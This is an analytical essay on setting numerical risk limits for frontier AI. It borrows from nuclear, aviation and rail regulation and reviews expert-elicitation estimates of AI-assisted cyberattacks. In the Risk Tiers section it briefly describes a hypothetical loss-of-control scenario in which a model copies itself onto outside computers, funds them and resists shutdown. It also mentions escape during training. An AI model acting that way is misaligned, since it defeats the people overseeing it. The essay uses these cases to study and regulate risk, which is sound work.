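Limits on individual risk can't distinguish a small accident from a disaster, so many regulators also use a frequency-fatality diagram. Its horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and its vertical axis shows how often accidents kill at least N people. Two downward-sloping lines divide the diagram. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable and risks below the lower line are acceptable.

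The Sandia researchers, advising the Federal Railroad Administration on whether to allow trains to carry or run on natural gas, recommended limits from a US fire-safety standard. For accidents that kill at least N people, the standard sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 a year divided by N, and the lower limit at 1 in 100,000 a year divided by N. An accident that kills at least 1,000 people is therefore unacceptable if its yearly chance is above 1 in a million, and acceptable if it is below 1 in 100 million.

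Suppose a gas terminal could have three kinds of accident. The table gives the expected number of each in a million years.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 | 100 | 106 | 200 | 2 |
| Fire | 50 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Explosion | 500 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |

When an analyst plots the fourth column against the second, all three points fall between the lines. If the explosion became three times as likely, its frequency would rise to 3 and the terminal would be unacceptable, even though leaks would still be far more common.

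On these lines, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A regulator that is especially averse to mass deaths can draw a steeper line, which requires large accidents to be rarer still.

### Reducing risk between the limits

If the gas terminal's risks fall between the upper and lower lines, its operator must usually still reduce them until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

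The rule comes from British safety law. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear plants, distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People are prepared to take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, whereas they live with a tolerable risk for the sake of its benefits and expect someone to control it and reduce it where possible.

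Suppose a new valve would halve the chance of the terminal's explosion for 40 years. It would prevent, on average,

500 deaths × 0.5 in a million × 40 years = 0.01 deaths.

If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £20,000. The operator should clearly install it for £15,000, and probably for £30,000, because the operator may refuse only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If the valve cost £2 million, the operator could reasonably refuse.

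Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues complain that ALARP is vague, encourages too much caution and discourages innovation. It is vague, since "grossly" is about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". But a British nuclear operator has to persuade the Office for Nuclear Regulation. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes how operators submit a safety case that lists the hazards and explains why reducing them further would cost too much, which the regulator then judges. Operators must also meet the upper limit, however expensive that is.

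### How regulators chose the levels

Regulators have mostly decided how much risk to allow by looking at risks people already take, copying other regulators or, less often, weighing costs against benefits.

HSE compared nuclear risks with everyday ones. Its upper limit for the public is close to the yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, and its lower limit is close to that of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The comparison makes the limits easier to understand, but people choose to drive and mostly don't choose to live near a reactor. The Federal Railroad Administration review cites an estimate by the risk researcher Chauncey Starr that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. If driving is voluntary, Starr's ratio would put the upper limit for a nuclear plant at 1 in 10 million a year, which is stricter than HSE's lower limit. HSE recognised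 that people may fear one hazard more than another that is equally likely to kill them, so it could use the comparison as a guide but couldn't set the limits from it alone.

Regulators most often set limits by copying existing ones, according to Koessler and colleagues, which may explain why so many share the same individual limit of one death in a million per year. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the EU's aviation regulator plans to extend the one-in-a-billion figure to a new technology, electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities.

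Shipping is the main example of cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators divided airlines' revenue, as a measure of aviation's benefit to society, by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. With invented figures, if airlines earn $1 billion for every death, a type of ship that earns $20 billion a year would be allowed to cause up to 20 deaths a year. The regulators chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. The method therefore relies on another industry's standard and on revenue being a fair measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that it would be for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

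Britain took years to choose its nuclear limits and involved the public. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could discuss them. A group of HSE officials wrote the guidelines with advice from scientists, a psychologist and an industrialist. HSE published the first version in February 1988 and the public's comments that November. A second inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, examined the document before HSE revised it in 1992. HSE wrote that the final judgement did not belong to experts alone, because other people have to bear the risk.

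HSE later extended the approach to other workplace risks. It issued a draft in 1999, received over 150 responses and published the final version, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, in 2001, fifteen years after Layfield's recommendation. The NRC also consulted the public on its goals and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor.

Regulators set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues, citing the Sandia review, report that the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. The laxer figure is a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one is a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

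Some of this spread may arise because the limits cover different things. Dutch guidance, for example, measures transport risk per kilometre, whereas the Sandia researchers recommend adding up the risk along the entire route. On a 500-kilometre railway, a limit of one accident in 100 million years per kilometre allows one in 200,000 years for the whole route. But different units are unlikely to explain all of a 100,000-fold difference. With limits this varied, a government setting one for AI could find a respectable precedent for almost any level it preferred.

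### How far the numbers bind

Koessler and colleagues found that other industries most often use risk thresholds directly, by comparing estimated risk with the limit before an activity goes ahead. American nuclear power is an exception, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether to propose new requirements for plants in general, including those already running.

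Sources disagree about whether the NRC's core-damage figure is binding. Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to show they meet it, but the Federal Railroad Administration review calls it an objective, "not a requirement". The review's description fits better with the NRC's own explanation of the purpose of its goals, quoted by Koessler and colleagues. Finland and France do impose a limit on core damage, which is ten times stricter than the NRC's figure.

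Britain's numerical targets for nuclear plants aren't legal limits, and operators don't have to use them. ONR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells its assessors to judge plants against these targets or an equivalent. In its 2001 document, HSE proposed numbers only for "very limited categories of risk", such as deaths. It expected companies to follow good practice whatever their risk estimates showed, so an operator can't use a low estimate to avoid a standard precaution.

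According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, Germany regulates hazardous sites by choosing reference accidents and requiring a safe distance from them, without assessing how often they might happen. These rules are clear and enforceable, so a regulator can be strict without estimating probabilities. However, they ignore accidents larger than the reference ones, such as the collapse of a tank. The Netherlands and Flanders instead apply numerical criteria to both new and existing sites.

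### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop for representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries and experts from AI companies, civil society and the EU's AI Office. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account, reports that participants, like the Frontier Model Forum, thought similar limits would be harder to set for AI because there have been few past incidents and the models are so general. They also noted that frontier systems are constantly changing. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

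Regulators can set numerical limits without a long accident record. British officials set Concorde's limits while engineers were still designing it. The Sandia researchers recommended limits for carrying natural gas by rail although American railways had no record of doing so, and suggested using accident rates for other hazardous cargoes if the similarity could be justified. Waiting also carries risks. Behrens and Özcan point out that governments have often introduced thresholds only after disasters. The United States, for example, passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

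But the reply mainly addresses doubts about choosing a limit. HSE could compare nuclear risk with traffic deaths without knowing how often reactors fail, but it needed evidence about reactors to judge whether a plant met the limit. Concorde's regulators could draw on the record of other aircraft. AI has a comparable record for some dangers, such as criminal hacking, which long predates frontier AI, but nobody has a record of how often advanced AI systems escape human control. Workshop participants made a similar distinction when they warned against applying one standard to every type of risk.

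The Forum's point about deliberate attackers is a more serious objection. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and doesn't consider it feasible to quantify errors by flight crews. If the FAA can't put a probability on the mistakes of trained pilots who want to land safely, its figures offer little precedent for estimating the behaviour of criminals.

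Nuclear regulators limit the deaths a power station causes, not the deaths people cause with its electricity. Because AI is so general, much of the harm people fear from it would come from how others use it. An AI regulator could set limits for only certain harms, such as deaths from biological attacks, but it would still have to account for users' choices. It also couldn't count only the risk to people within 50 miles, since a model's users and their victims can be anywhere.

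A limit on deaths or accidents can stay in place as technology changes because it doesn't depend on a particular design. The FAA, for example, still uses numbers from the Concorde era. This makes the pace of AI development less of an obstacle to setting limits, even though Britain took six years to settle its nuclear limits and AI developers release new models every few months. Each new system still has to be assessed, however, and a developer that changes its model after the assessment may have to repeat it.

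Aviation's treatment of complex software may be a better precedent for AI than its billion-hour figure. In 1998, a working group advising the FAA warned that methods designed for simpler equipment might be inadequate for highly integrated systems that rely on software. The FAA and manufacturers added checks on how companies develop and test such systems. The FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors affect the outcome for anyone to calculate a probability. When a new system lacks data, the FAA expects manufacturers to build in extra caution, which they can relax as evidence from service accumulates. An AI regulator could likewise set numerical limits for the dangers it can estimate and require specific safeguards against the rest.

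## The case for numerical limits on AI risk

Advocates of numerical limits mostly accept that developers can test a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But they argue that a developer who sets a capability threshold is still deciding how much harm to risk, without telling anyone. Some advocates want a numerical limit to determine whether a developer may proceed. Others would use it mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, or would apply it only to dangers that analysts can model.

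### The limit inside a capability threshold

SaferAI, which grades AI companies on risk management, recounts a typical argument in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. One person thinks Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are too weak for the models they cover, because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5%. When asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, arguing that nobody could reduce it much further and that holding back might be just as risky.

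More testing might help these two people agree on how likely the scenario is. But they could agree on 5% and still disagree about whether to release the model. SaferAI argues that capability thresholds hide this second disagreement, because outsiders can't challenge a figure that a company hasn't published. SaferAI suspects that some companies make such estimates but keep them private because numbers seem unserious.

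Even the 5% in this example is incomplete, because the speaker doesn't say what period it covers, which a properly written limit would have to specify. A 5% chance every year would make the disaster more likely than not within 14 years, whereas 5% over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, argues that the main advantage of a risk limit is that it concerns harm to society, which a company might otherwise ignore. The paper observes that developers setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether a capability could lead to a disaster, and pay less attention to how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. A numerical limit would therefore sometimes let a developer release a model that a capability threshold would block.

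### One budget for different dangers

Numerical limits on the risks from hacking and biological weapons can use the same unit, such as expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues think this would help companies divide their safety spending more consistently. They concede that estimates alone could provide the same benefit. A limit also commits a company to act when an estimate is too high, which it could otherwise ignore.

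*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's main proposal, proposes treating the limit as a budget. A developer may divide a fixed total of risk among whichever capabilities it wants to improve. Suppose the total is ten expected deaths a year, and a developer that wants to sell a better programming assistant assigns seven to hacking and three to biology. If its next model would bring the risk from biology to five expected deaths a year, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or reduce the risk from hacking to five.

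The budget makes such trade-offs visible, but it doesn't ensure that they're fair. Campos and colleagues would let experts consider a developer's strategic priorities when dividing the total. If a company wanted to sell a programming assistant, it could be allowed more cyberattack risk, and hospitals might then suffer more attacks even though the total risk stayed the same.

### Deciding before there is a product to sell

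Verbal tiers usually don't specify how much risk may remain after safeguards. Developers therefore have to decide this once the product is ready, when they are tempted to find the risk acceptable, whereas a numerical limit would settle the question earlier.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical limit may tempt companies to manipulate their risk estimates. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 can't easily argue that 2 in 10,000 is acceptable, but it can adjust its assumptions until the estimate is 0.9 in 10,000. One of their remedies is to have different assessors estimate different steps on the path to harm. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much the model helps with planning, another how much it helps with obtaining materials, and others how much it helps with producing, preparing and releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one step would find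 it harder to keep the total below the limit, although someone still has to combine the estimates.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, to forecast which capability thresholds the model will cross, and then prepare the safeguards. During training they would only have to measure the model's actual capabilities and look for unforeseen dangers. This should also reduce delays, since developers wouldn't be starting their risk analysis close to a release date.

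### Choosing safeguards and informing the public

A limit on harm leaves developers free to decide how to meet it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives an example with arbitrary figures, in which a new way of training models to refuse requests costs $500,000 and reduces the dangerous help that people can extract by 10%. A developer could compare this with other safeguards and choose the cheapest combination that meets the limit. Companies would also have a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring a particular one might keep it in use long after it was obsolete.

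SaferAI says that numerical limits would make regulators' jobs easier, but Koessler and colleagues warn that checking compliance would take a lot of effort and expertise. These claims concern different tasks, setting a limit and enforcing it. A regulator can write "no more than 1 in 10,000 a year" without knowing which safeguards will exist in three years. Enforcing that limit is much harder than checking whether a company screens its users, because the regulator must examine each company's reasoning and may need to produce its own estimate. Caputo and colleagues accept that regulators might do better to require some safeguards regardless of cost, such as strong protection against theft of a model's weights, especially while the science is young or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

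Published numbers would also give the public a better idea of the risk it is being asked to accept. People could compare the numbers with the risk from a chemical plant and add up the risks from different companies, which they can't do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". If five developers each stay just below a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, together they may expose the public to a risk of nearly 5 in 10,000 a year. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussion usually concerns individual companies' procedures, although society bears the risk from all the companies combined.

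### From a limit to a capability threshold

Developers who adopt a numerical limit on risk can keep using capability tests. Koessler and colleagues explain how to derive capability thresholds from the limit. Once the limit is set, analysts use threat modelling to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed it.

Suppose a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Ten groups might carry out such an attack, and each has a 5% chance of trying in any year. On average there are

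10 × 0.05 = 0.5 attempts a year.

Without the model, 0.01% of attempts succeed. With its help, 0.05% would. The model therefore adds

0.5 × (0.05% − 0.01%) = 0.02%, or 2 in 10,000 a year,

which is twice the limit. Now suppose that safeguards stop 60% of the model's assistance, and that this reduces its effect on the success rate by the same proportion. The addition falls to

2 in 10,000 × 0.4 = 0.8 in 10,000,

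and the developer can release the model.

The same calculation in reverse gives the capability threshold. If there is an average of one attempt every two years, a model can raise the success rate by 0.02 percentage points, from 0.01% to 0.03%, before it adds 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk. A model that would raise the rate above 0.03% therefore needs safeguards, and the calculation also gives their minimum strength.

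| Success rate with the model's help | Added yearly probability without safeguards | Share of assistance that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 0.05% | 2 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.06% | 2.5 in 10,000 | 60% |
| 0.11% | 5 in 10,000 | 80% |
| 0.21% | 10 in 10,000 | 90% |

If the best available safeguards stop 80% of the assistance, the developer can't safely release a model above a second capability threshold of 0.11%, even with those safeguards. Campos and colleagues note that any two of the limit, the capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. They think developers usually have little choice about safeguards, because few exist for the most serious dangers, so in practice developers would have to restrict capabilities. Caputo and colleagues add that attackers can currently remove or get around many safeguards, so some extremely capable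 systems may be unacceptable however many protections a developer adds.

Because no laboratory can directly measure whether a model raises the success rate of a terrorist attack to 0.03%, someone has to translate that figure into a test. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. Evaluators could ask them, for example, which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would become the test. Evaluators would do much the same work as they do now, but the pass mark would correspond to an estimated amount of harm.

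The capability threshold would also change with the number of groups interested in such an attack. If intelligence agencies learned that there were twenty, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and stopping 60% of the assistance would no longer be enough for the original model. If there were only one, the threshold would rise to 0.21% and the model would need no safeguards. A developer using verbal tiers might not think to revise them in either case. But this makes the threshold depend heavily on an estimate that may be little more than a guess.

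### When the number decides

Campos and colleagues propose a strict version, in which a developer whose safeguards are too weak for its model's capabilities must pause development until they are strong enough. Delaying the release isn't enough, because a model might escape human control during training.

They would eventually express the limit as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. For now, they would accept a numerical probability for a scenario described in words, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They offer this only as an illustration, but it shows that a strict rule can still allow a lot of risk. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in a decade is about 65%, and "damage" could mean anything from a brief power cut to the failure of a dam.

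Campos and colleagues also admit that current methods can't rigorously show that a given set of safeguards keeps risk below a limit, which makes their rule hard to apply. Requiring rigorous proof would stop every developer whose models crossed a capability threshold, but a regulator that accepted weaker evidence would have to decide how much was enough, which is close to the judgement that companies make now.

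In December 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). He didn't propose a number. He considered "safe" too poorly defined to serve as a requirement and wanted to begin by prohibiting a few obviously unacceptable behaviours.

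Two years later, on 2 December 2025, Russell gave a figure in pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. In the testimony, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and that it should be no worse than the background risk from hazards such as asteroids. In an interview published the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

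Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so it isn't obvious why it should have to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. The American fire-safety standard that researchers recommended for gas trains divides the permitted frequency by the number of deaths. If the standard were extended to eight billion deaths, its upper limit would be 1 in 8 trillion a year. The extinction risk from natural hazards is probably higher than that already, so the comparison with asteroids supports Russell's figure better than the comparison with reactors does.

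Russell's claims about how far the industry exceeds his limit have varied. In the December interview he said AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that by February the factor had become "10 to 50 million". He was presumably using his limit of 1 in 100 million for extinction, which would put the risk from AI at 10% to 50%. He had just mentioned a limit of 1 in 10 million for European nuclear plants, but ten million times that would make disaster certain.

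The larger factor also seems to come from comparing a yearly limit with estimates that cover many years or no stated period. If a 25% chance of extinction were spread over 25 years, the yearly risk would be about 1%, which is a million times Russell's limit rather than 25 million times. His conclusion still holds, because even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be a thousand times what he thinks people would accept.

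Russell testified that extinction risk is very difficult to estimate, partly because nobody understands how AI systems work. He still supports the limit because he puts the burden of proof on the developer, who couldn't release a system without showing that the risk is below 1 in 100 million. Today that would amount to a ban on any system that could plausibly threaten humanity, until someone finds a way to prove such systems safe. A developer could plan around the budget that Campos and colleagues propose, but could do little to meet Russell's limit except research.

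He has sometimes argued for limits without insisting on that figure. At the time of the New Delhi summit, he told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", so extinction would have one limit among several. In September 2026, he called for "non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing AI systems, like those for aeroplanes and medicines, without giving a number (NDTV, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*).

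### When the number informs

Koessler and colleagues recommend a more moderate version, in which companies would continue to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Companies would use the limit to help set those thresholds, along with expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as not depending on a single safeguard.

Companies could also compare a model's estimated risk with the limit directly, in case a capability threshold was badly placed or out of date. Exceeding the limit wouldn't automatically stop a release, but it might require the company to run more thorough tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

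This version is less vulnerable to poor estimates, since one mistaken figure isn't enough to get a harmless model halted or a dangerous one approved. But it gives companies back some of the discretion that a limit was supposed to remove. In the invented example, the calculation puts the capability threshold at 0.03%. Koessler and colleagues would allow a company to leave it at 0.05% if the capability had substantial benefits or the company had good reasons to think the estimate unreliable. A company could often make one of those arguments, and would have a commercial incentive to do so.

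The number would be most useful here if companies had to publish it. A company that kept its threshold at 0.05% would then have to explain why it had accepted an added risk of 2 in 10,000 when its stated limit was 1 in 10,000. Critics could dispute the benefits the company claimed or the faults it found in the estimate.

Koessler and colleagues expect companies to give the limit more weight as estimates improve. Until then, they want companies and regulators to practise making estimates and to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. SaferAI makes a similar argument from the history of nuclear power. The first risk estimates there were poor, but making them led experts to publish their methods and improve those methods under outside criticism. A company that waits for reliable estimates before setting any limit has less reason to produce them.

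### Numbers where modelling works

Supporters of both versions later co-wrote a compromise, *Risk Tiers*, in June 2025. Its fifteen authors included Campos, Papadatos and Malcolm Murray from the SaferAI paper, and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The memo summarises an expert meeting, so it doesn't show that any of them had abandoned their earlier views, but it does suggest that they could agree on where to start.

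Caputo and colleagues would keep the tiers that companies already use but define them by expected harm. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing serious harm might fall into an acceptable tier, and one with a 5% chance into an unacceptable tier. Where the uncertainty is too great for numbers, analysts would define tiers by how much of a harmful scenario had come true. Suppose the scenario is that a model copies itself onto outside computers, earns money to pay for them and resists attempts to shut it down. A model that had done all of this would belong in the top tier, and one that had only copied itself would belong in a lower tier. Analysts would use capability alone only where scenarios didn't work either.

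Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start quantifying AI risk, because it has a record of attacks from before AI and existing systems for reporting them. AI-assisted hackers will also probably break into weakly defended systems before strongly defended ones, which would give analysts smaller incidents to learn from before a major one. Caputo and colleagues expect loss of control to be harder to quantify because its possible outcomes vary so much, and they consider damage to fundamental rights inherently hard to quantify.

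Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer to allow for errors, and it should be larger where measurements are worse and the possible harm is greater. Suppose the risk estimate in the invented example could be too low by a factor of two. A cautious regulator would then require an estimate of no more than 0.5 in 10,000, and the model that passed with 0.8 would fail. Its safeguards would have to stop 75% of the assistance instead of 50%. If the estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, the safeguards would have to stop 95%. A developer could therefore save money by reducing the uncertainty in its estimate.

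The compromise is sensible, but someone has to decide when a danger is too uncertain for numbers. Caputo and colleagues say this happens when the error bars are "unacceptably large", but they don't specify how large that is. A developer that expected to exceed a numerical limit would have a reason to argue for a scenario instead. The compromise also loses one advantage of numbers, because a company can't put hacking and loss of control on one scale if it measures only one of them. Loss of control is also among the dangers least likely to get a firm limit, though it is the one many people would most like to see limited.

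### Value judgements in numbers and in words

A common objection to numerical limits is that they disguise moral choices as technical ones. Setting a figure like 1 in 10,000 requires deciding how to weigh deaths against a technology's benefits, how much to spend on preventing those deaths, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues accept that these judgements are difficult and that people may never agree on them, but reply that companies already make them implicitly whenever they develop or release a model.

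The invented example supports this reply. Suppose a company unaware of the numerical limit writes a verbal tier that requires safeguards for any model that would "significantly help" an attacker. Its staff interpret this as tripling the attacker's chance of success, from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is the same threshold the numerical limit set. If there are ten groups, each with a 5% yearly chance of trying, the company has accepted an added risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year from models without safeguards. It has made the same moral choice as a company that published the number, but neither its staff nor the public can see that choice.

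Readers also can't infer every judgement behind a limit from the number alone. The limit in the example covers attacks that kill 1,000 people, but not an attack that blinds 10,000. It also treats all victims alike. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk limits tend to reflect concern for total harm and benefit more than for fairness or rights, though the people who set them can correct for this. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Anyone who publishes a limit on AI risk should therefore also publish the reasons for it.

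Qualitative tiers do have the advantage that people with different values can agree on them. A company, a regulator and a campaign group might all want safeguards on a model that helps novices make weapons, even if they could never agree on how many deaths are tolerable. If they had to agree on a number first, they might end up with no threshold, which is a good reason to adopt a qualitative tier while they debate the number. But the tier would establish only when safeguards are needed, so they would still have to decide how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

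## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to bind a decision

A numerical limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a model's risk exceeds it. That doesn't always require a precise estimate. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the true risk is 1 in 10, an estimate that is a hundred times too low is still above the limit. Advocates of numerical limits therefore have to show that the errors in their estimates are smaller than the gap between the risks people would accept and the risks they wouldn't.

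Advocates of capability tiers have to show that evaluators can measure capability more reliably than analysts can estimate risk. They also need a way to judge whether safeguards are adequate without relying on the risk estimates they distrust.

Most attempts to produce numbers concern cybercrime, which has a record from before AI. SaferAI has led several of them.

### From hacking puzzles to probabilities

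In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts what a model's test results imply about criminals' chances of success. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into the systems of a large American company and installs malware. The study covered only one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of completing this step without AI.

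The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For the five they looked at, those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

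They thought the models of early 2025 raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

These figures come from very few people. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop that allowed 15 minutes per task. They excluded the answers of two of the experts, who had misread the question. One participant's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after a five-minute discussion.

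The experts worked in two groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

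A larger sample would have made the average more stable but wouldn't have resolved this disagreement about what the puzzles show. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of the same kind won't help. They would prefer that evaluators measure the steps of an attack more directly, for example by comparing how people perform with and without a model.

### Nine models of cyberattack

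*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine complete attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by highly capable institutions. As in the hospital example, each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, their yearly attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

The team first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using data from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. It then asked experts how each factor would change as AI became able to solve harder benchmark tasks. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, recommends this format because it reduces overconfidence. A computer then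 picked a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a range for the total damage.

The process is a lot of work for the experts. The team approached 43 and recruited nine, who worked on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for that attack alone. For the other eight attacks, the team asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented people with different professional backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

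In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage, and systems able to complete every benchmark task increased it further. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell at first. One reason was that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, so they lowered several factors slightly, which produced a large fall when the factors were multiplied. They also gave narrower ranges than the estimates for a world without AI. This lowered the average by excluding some of the rare, very expensive attacks, so that part of the fall is a result of the method and not evidence about crime.

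Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the attack on smaller businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. A company whose limit lay between the two estimates could pass or fail depending on which panel it used.

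Multiplication causes a further problem if the factors are related. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat them as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose analysts can't tell whether AI gives an attacker a 10% or a 50% chance at each of five steps, and consider both equally likely. If the steps are unrelated, the average chance at each is 30%, and the chance of completing all five is

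0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%.

If a single ability determines success at all five steps, the attacker's chance is either 10% at every step or 50% at every step. The chance of completing the attack is then either 0.001% or 3.1%, which averages about 1.6%, more than six times as high. Murray and colleagues partly account for this dependence by tying the factors to benchmark scores and taking each set of values from one expert at a time.

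The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. It assumes that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, and it doesn't model in any detail how defenders would respond. A release decision depends heavily on both, since a developer needs to know the risk that remains after its safeguards. The team hopes that publishing figures now will let experts find the particular number they disagree about, which they can't do with a verbal rating.

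### Bands and borrowed figures

Other work makes weaker claims to precision. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The nuclear industry uses this method to break an accident into smaller events and estimate each one. As Jackson and colleagues describe the framework, assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the resources it can use and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and record their assumptions. They also consider harm from the system's incompetence, which a test for dangerous abilities would miss.

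The result is a set of risk bands instead of exact probabilities. This suits the quality of the evidence, but borderline cases are still difficult. If the top two bands are unacceptable, a developer whose model is near the bottom of the second-highest band will want to argue that it belongs in the band below.

A more recent attempt, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), starts from a total of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime and divides it among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware against smaller businesses, for example, gets

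500,000 attempts × 20% success × $550,000 = $55 billion.

The three inputs are assumptions the researchers chose to illustrate the method, and they warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation. The calculation is easy to follow and to correct, but for now the $55 billion estimate is no more reliable than those assumptions.

### Testing the simulated experts

If simulated experts were reliable, developers could update their risk estimates for every new model. A conventional study with several rounds of human experts typically takes three to four months, and the model may have a successor by then.

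Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels of experts on questions with known answers. They hid an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from other systems' scores. Panels built on two leading models were off by only about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, far better than simple guesses such as the average of the other scores. But the ranges the panels gave as plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz say that readers shouldn't treat them as calibrated confidence intervals. A regulator that wanted to apply a limit to the top of a range would need better-calibrated ranges.

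Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting crime. The panel could see how similar systems had performed on the same tasks, but nobody can look up how often a given type of attacker would succeed against a given type of hospital.

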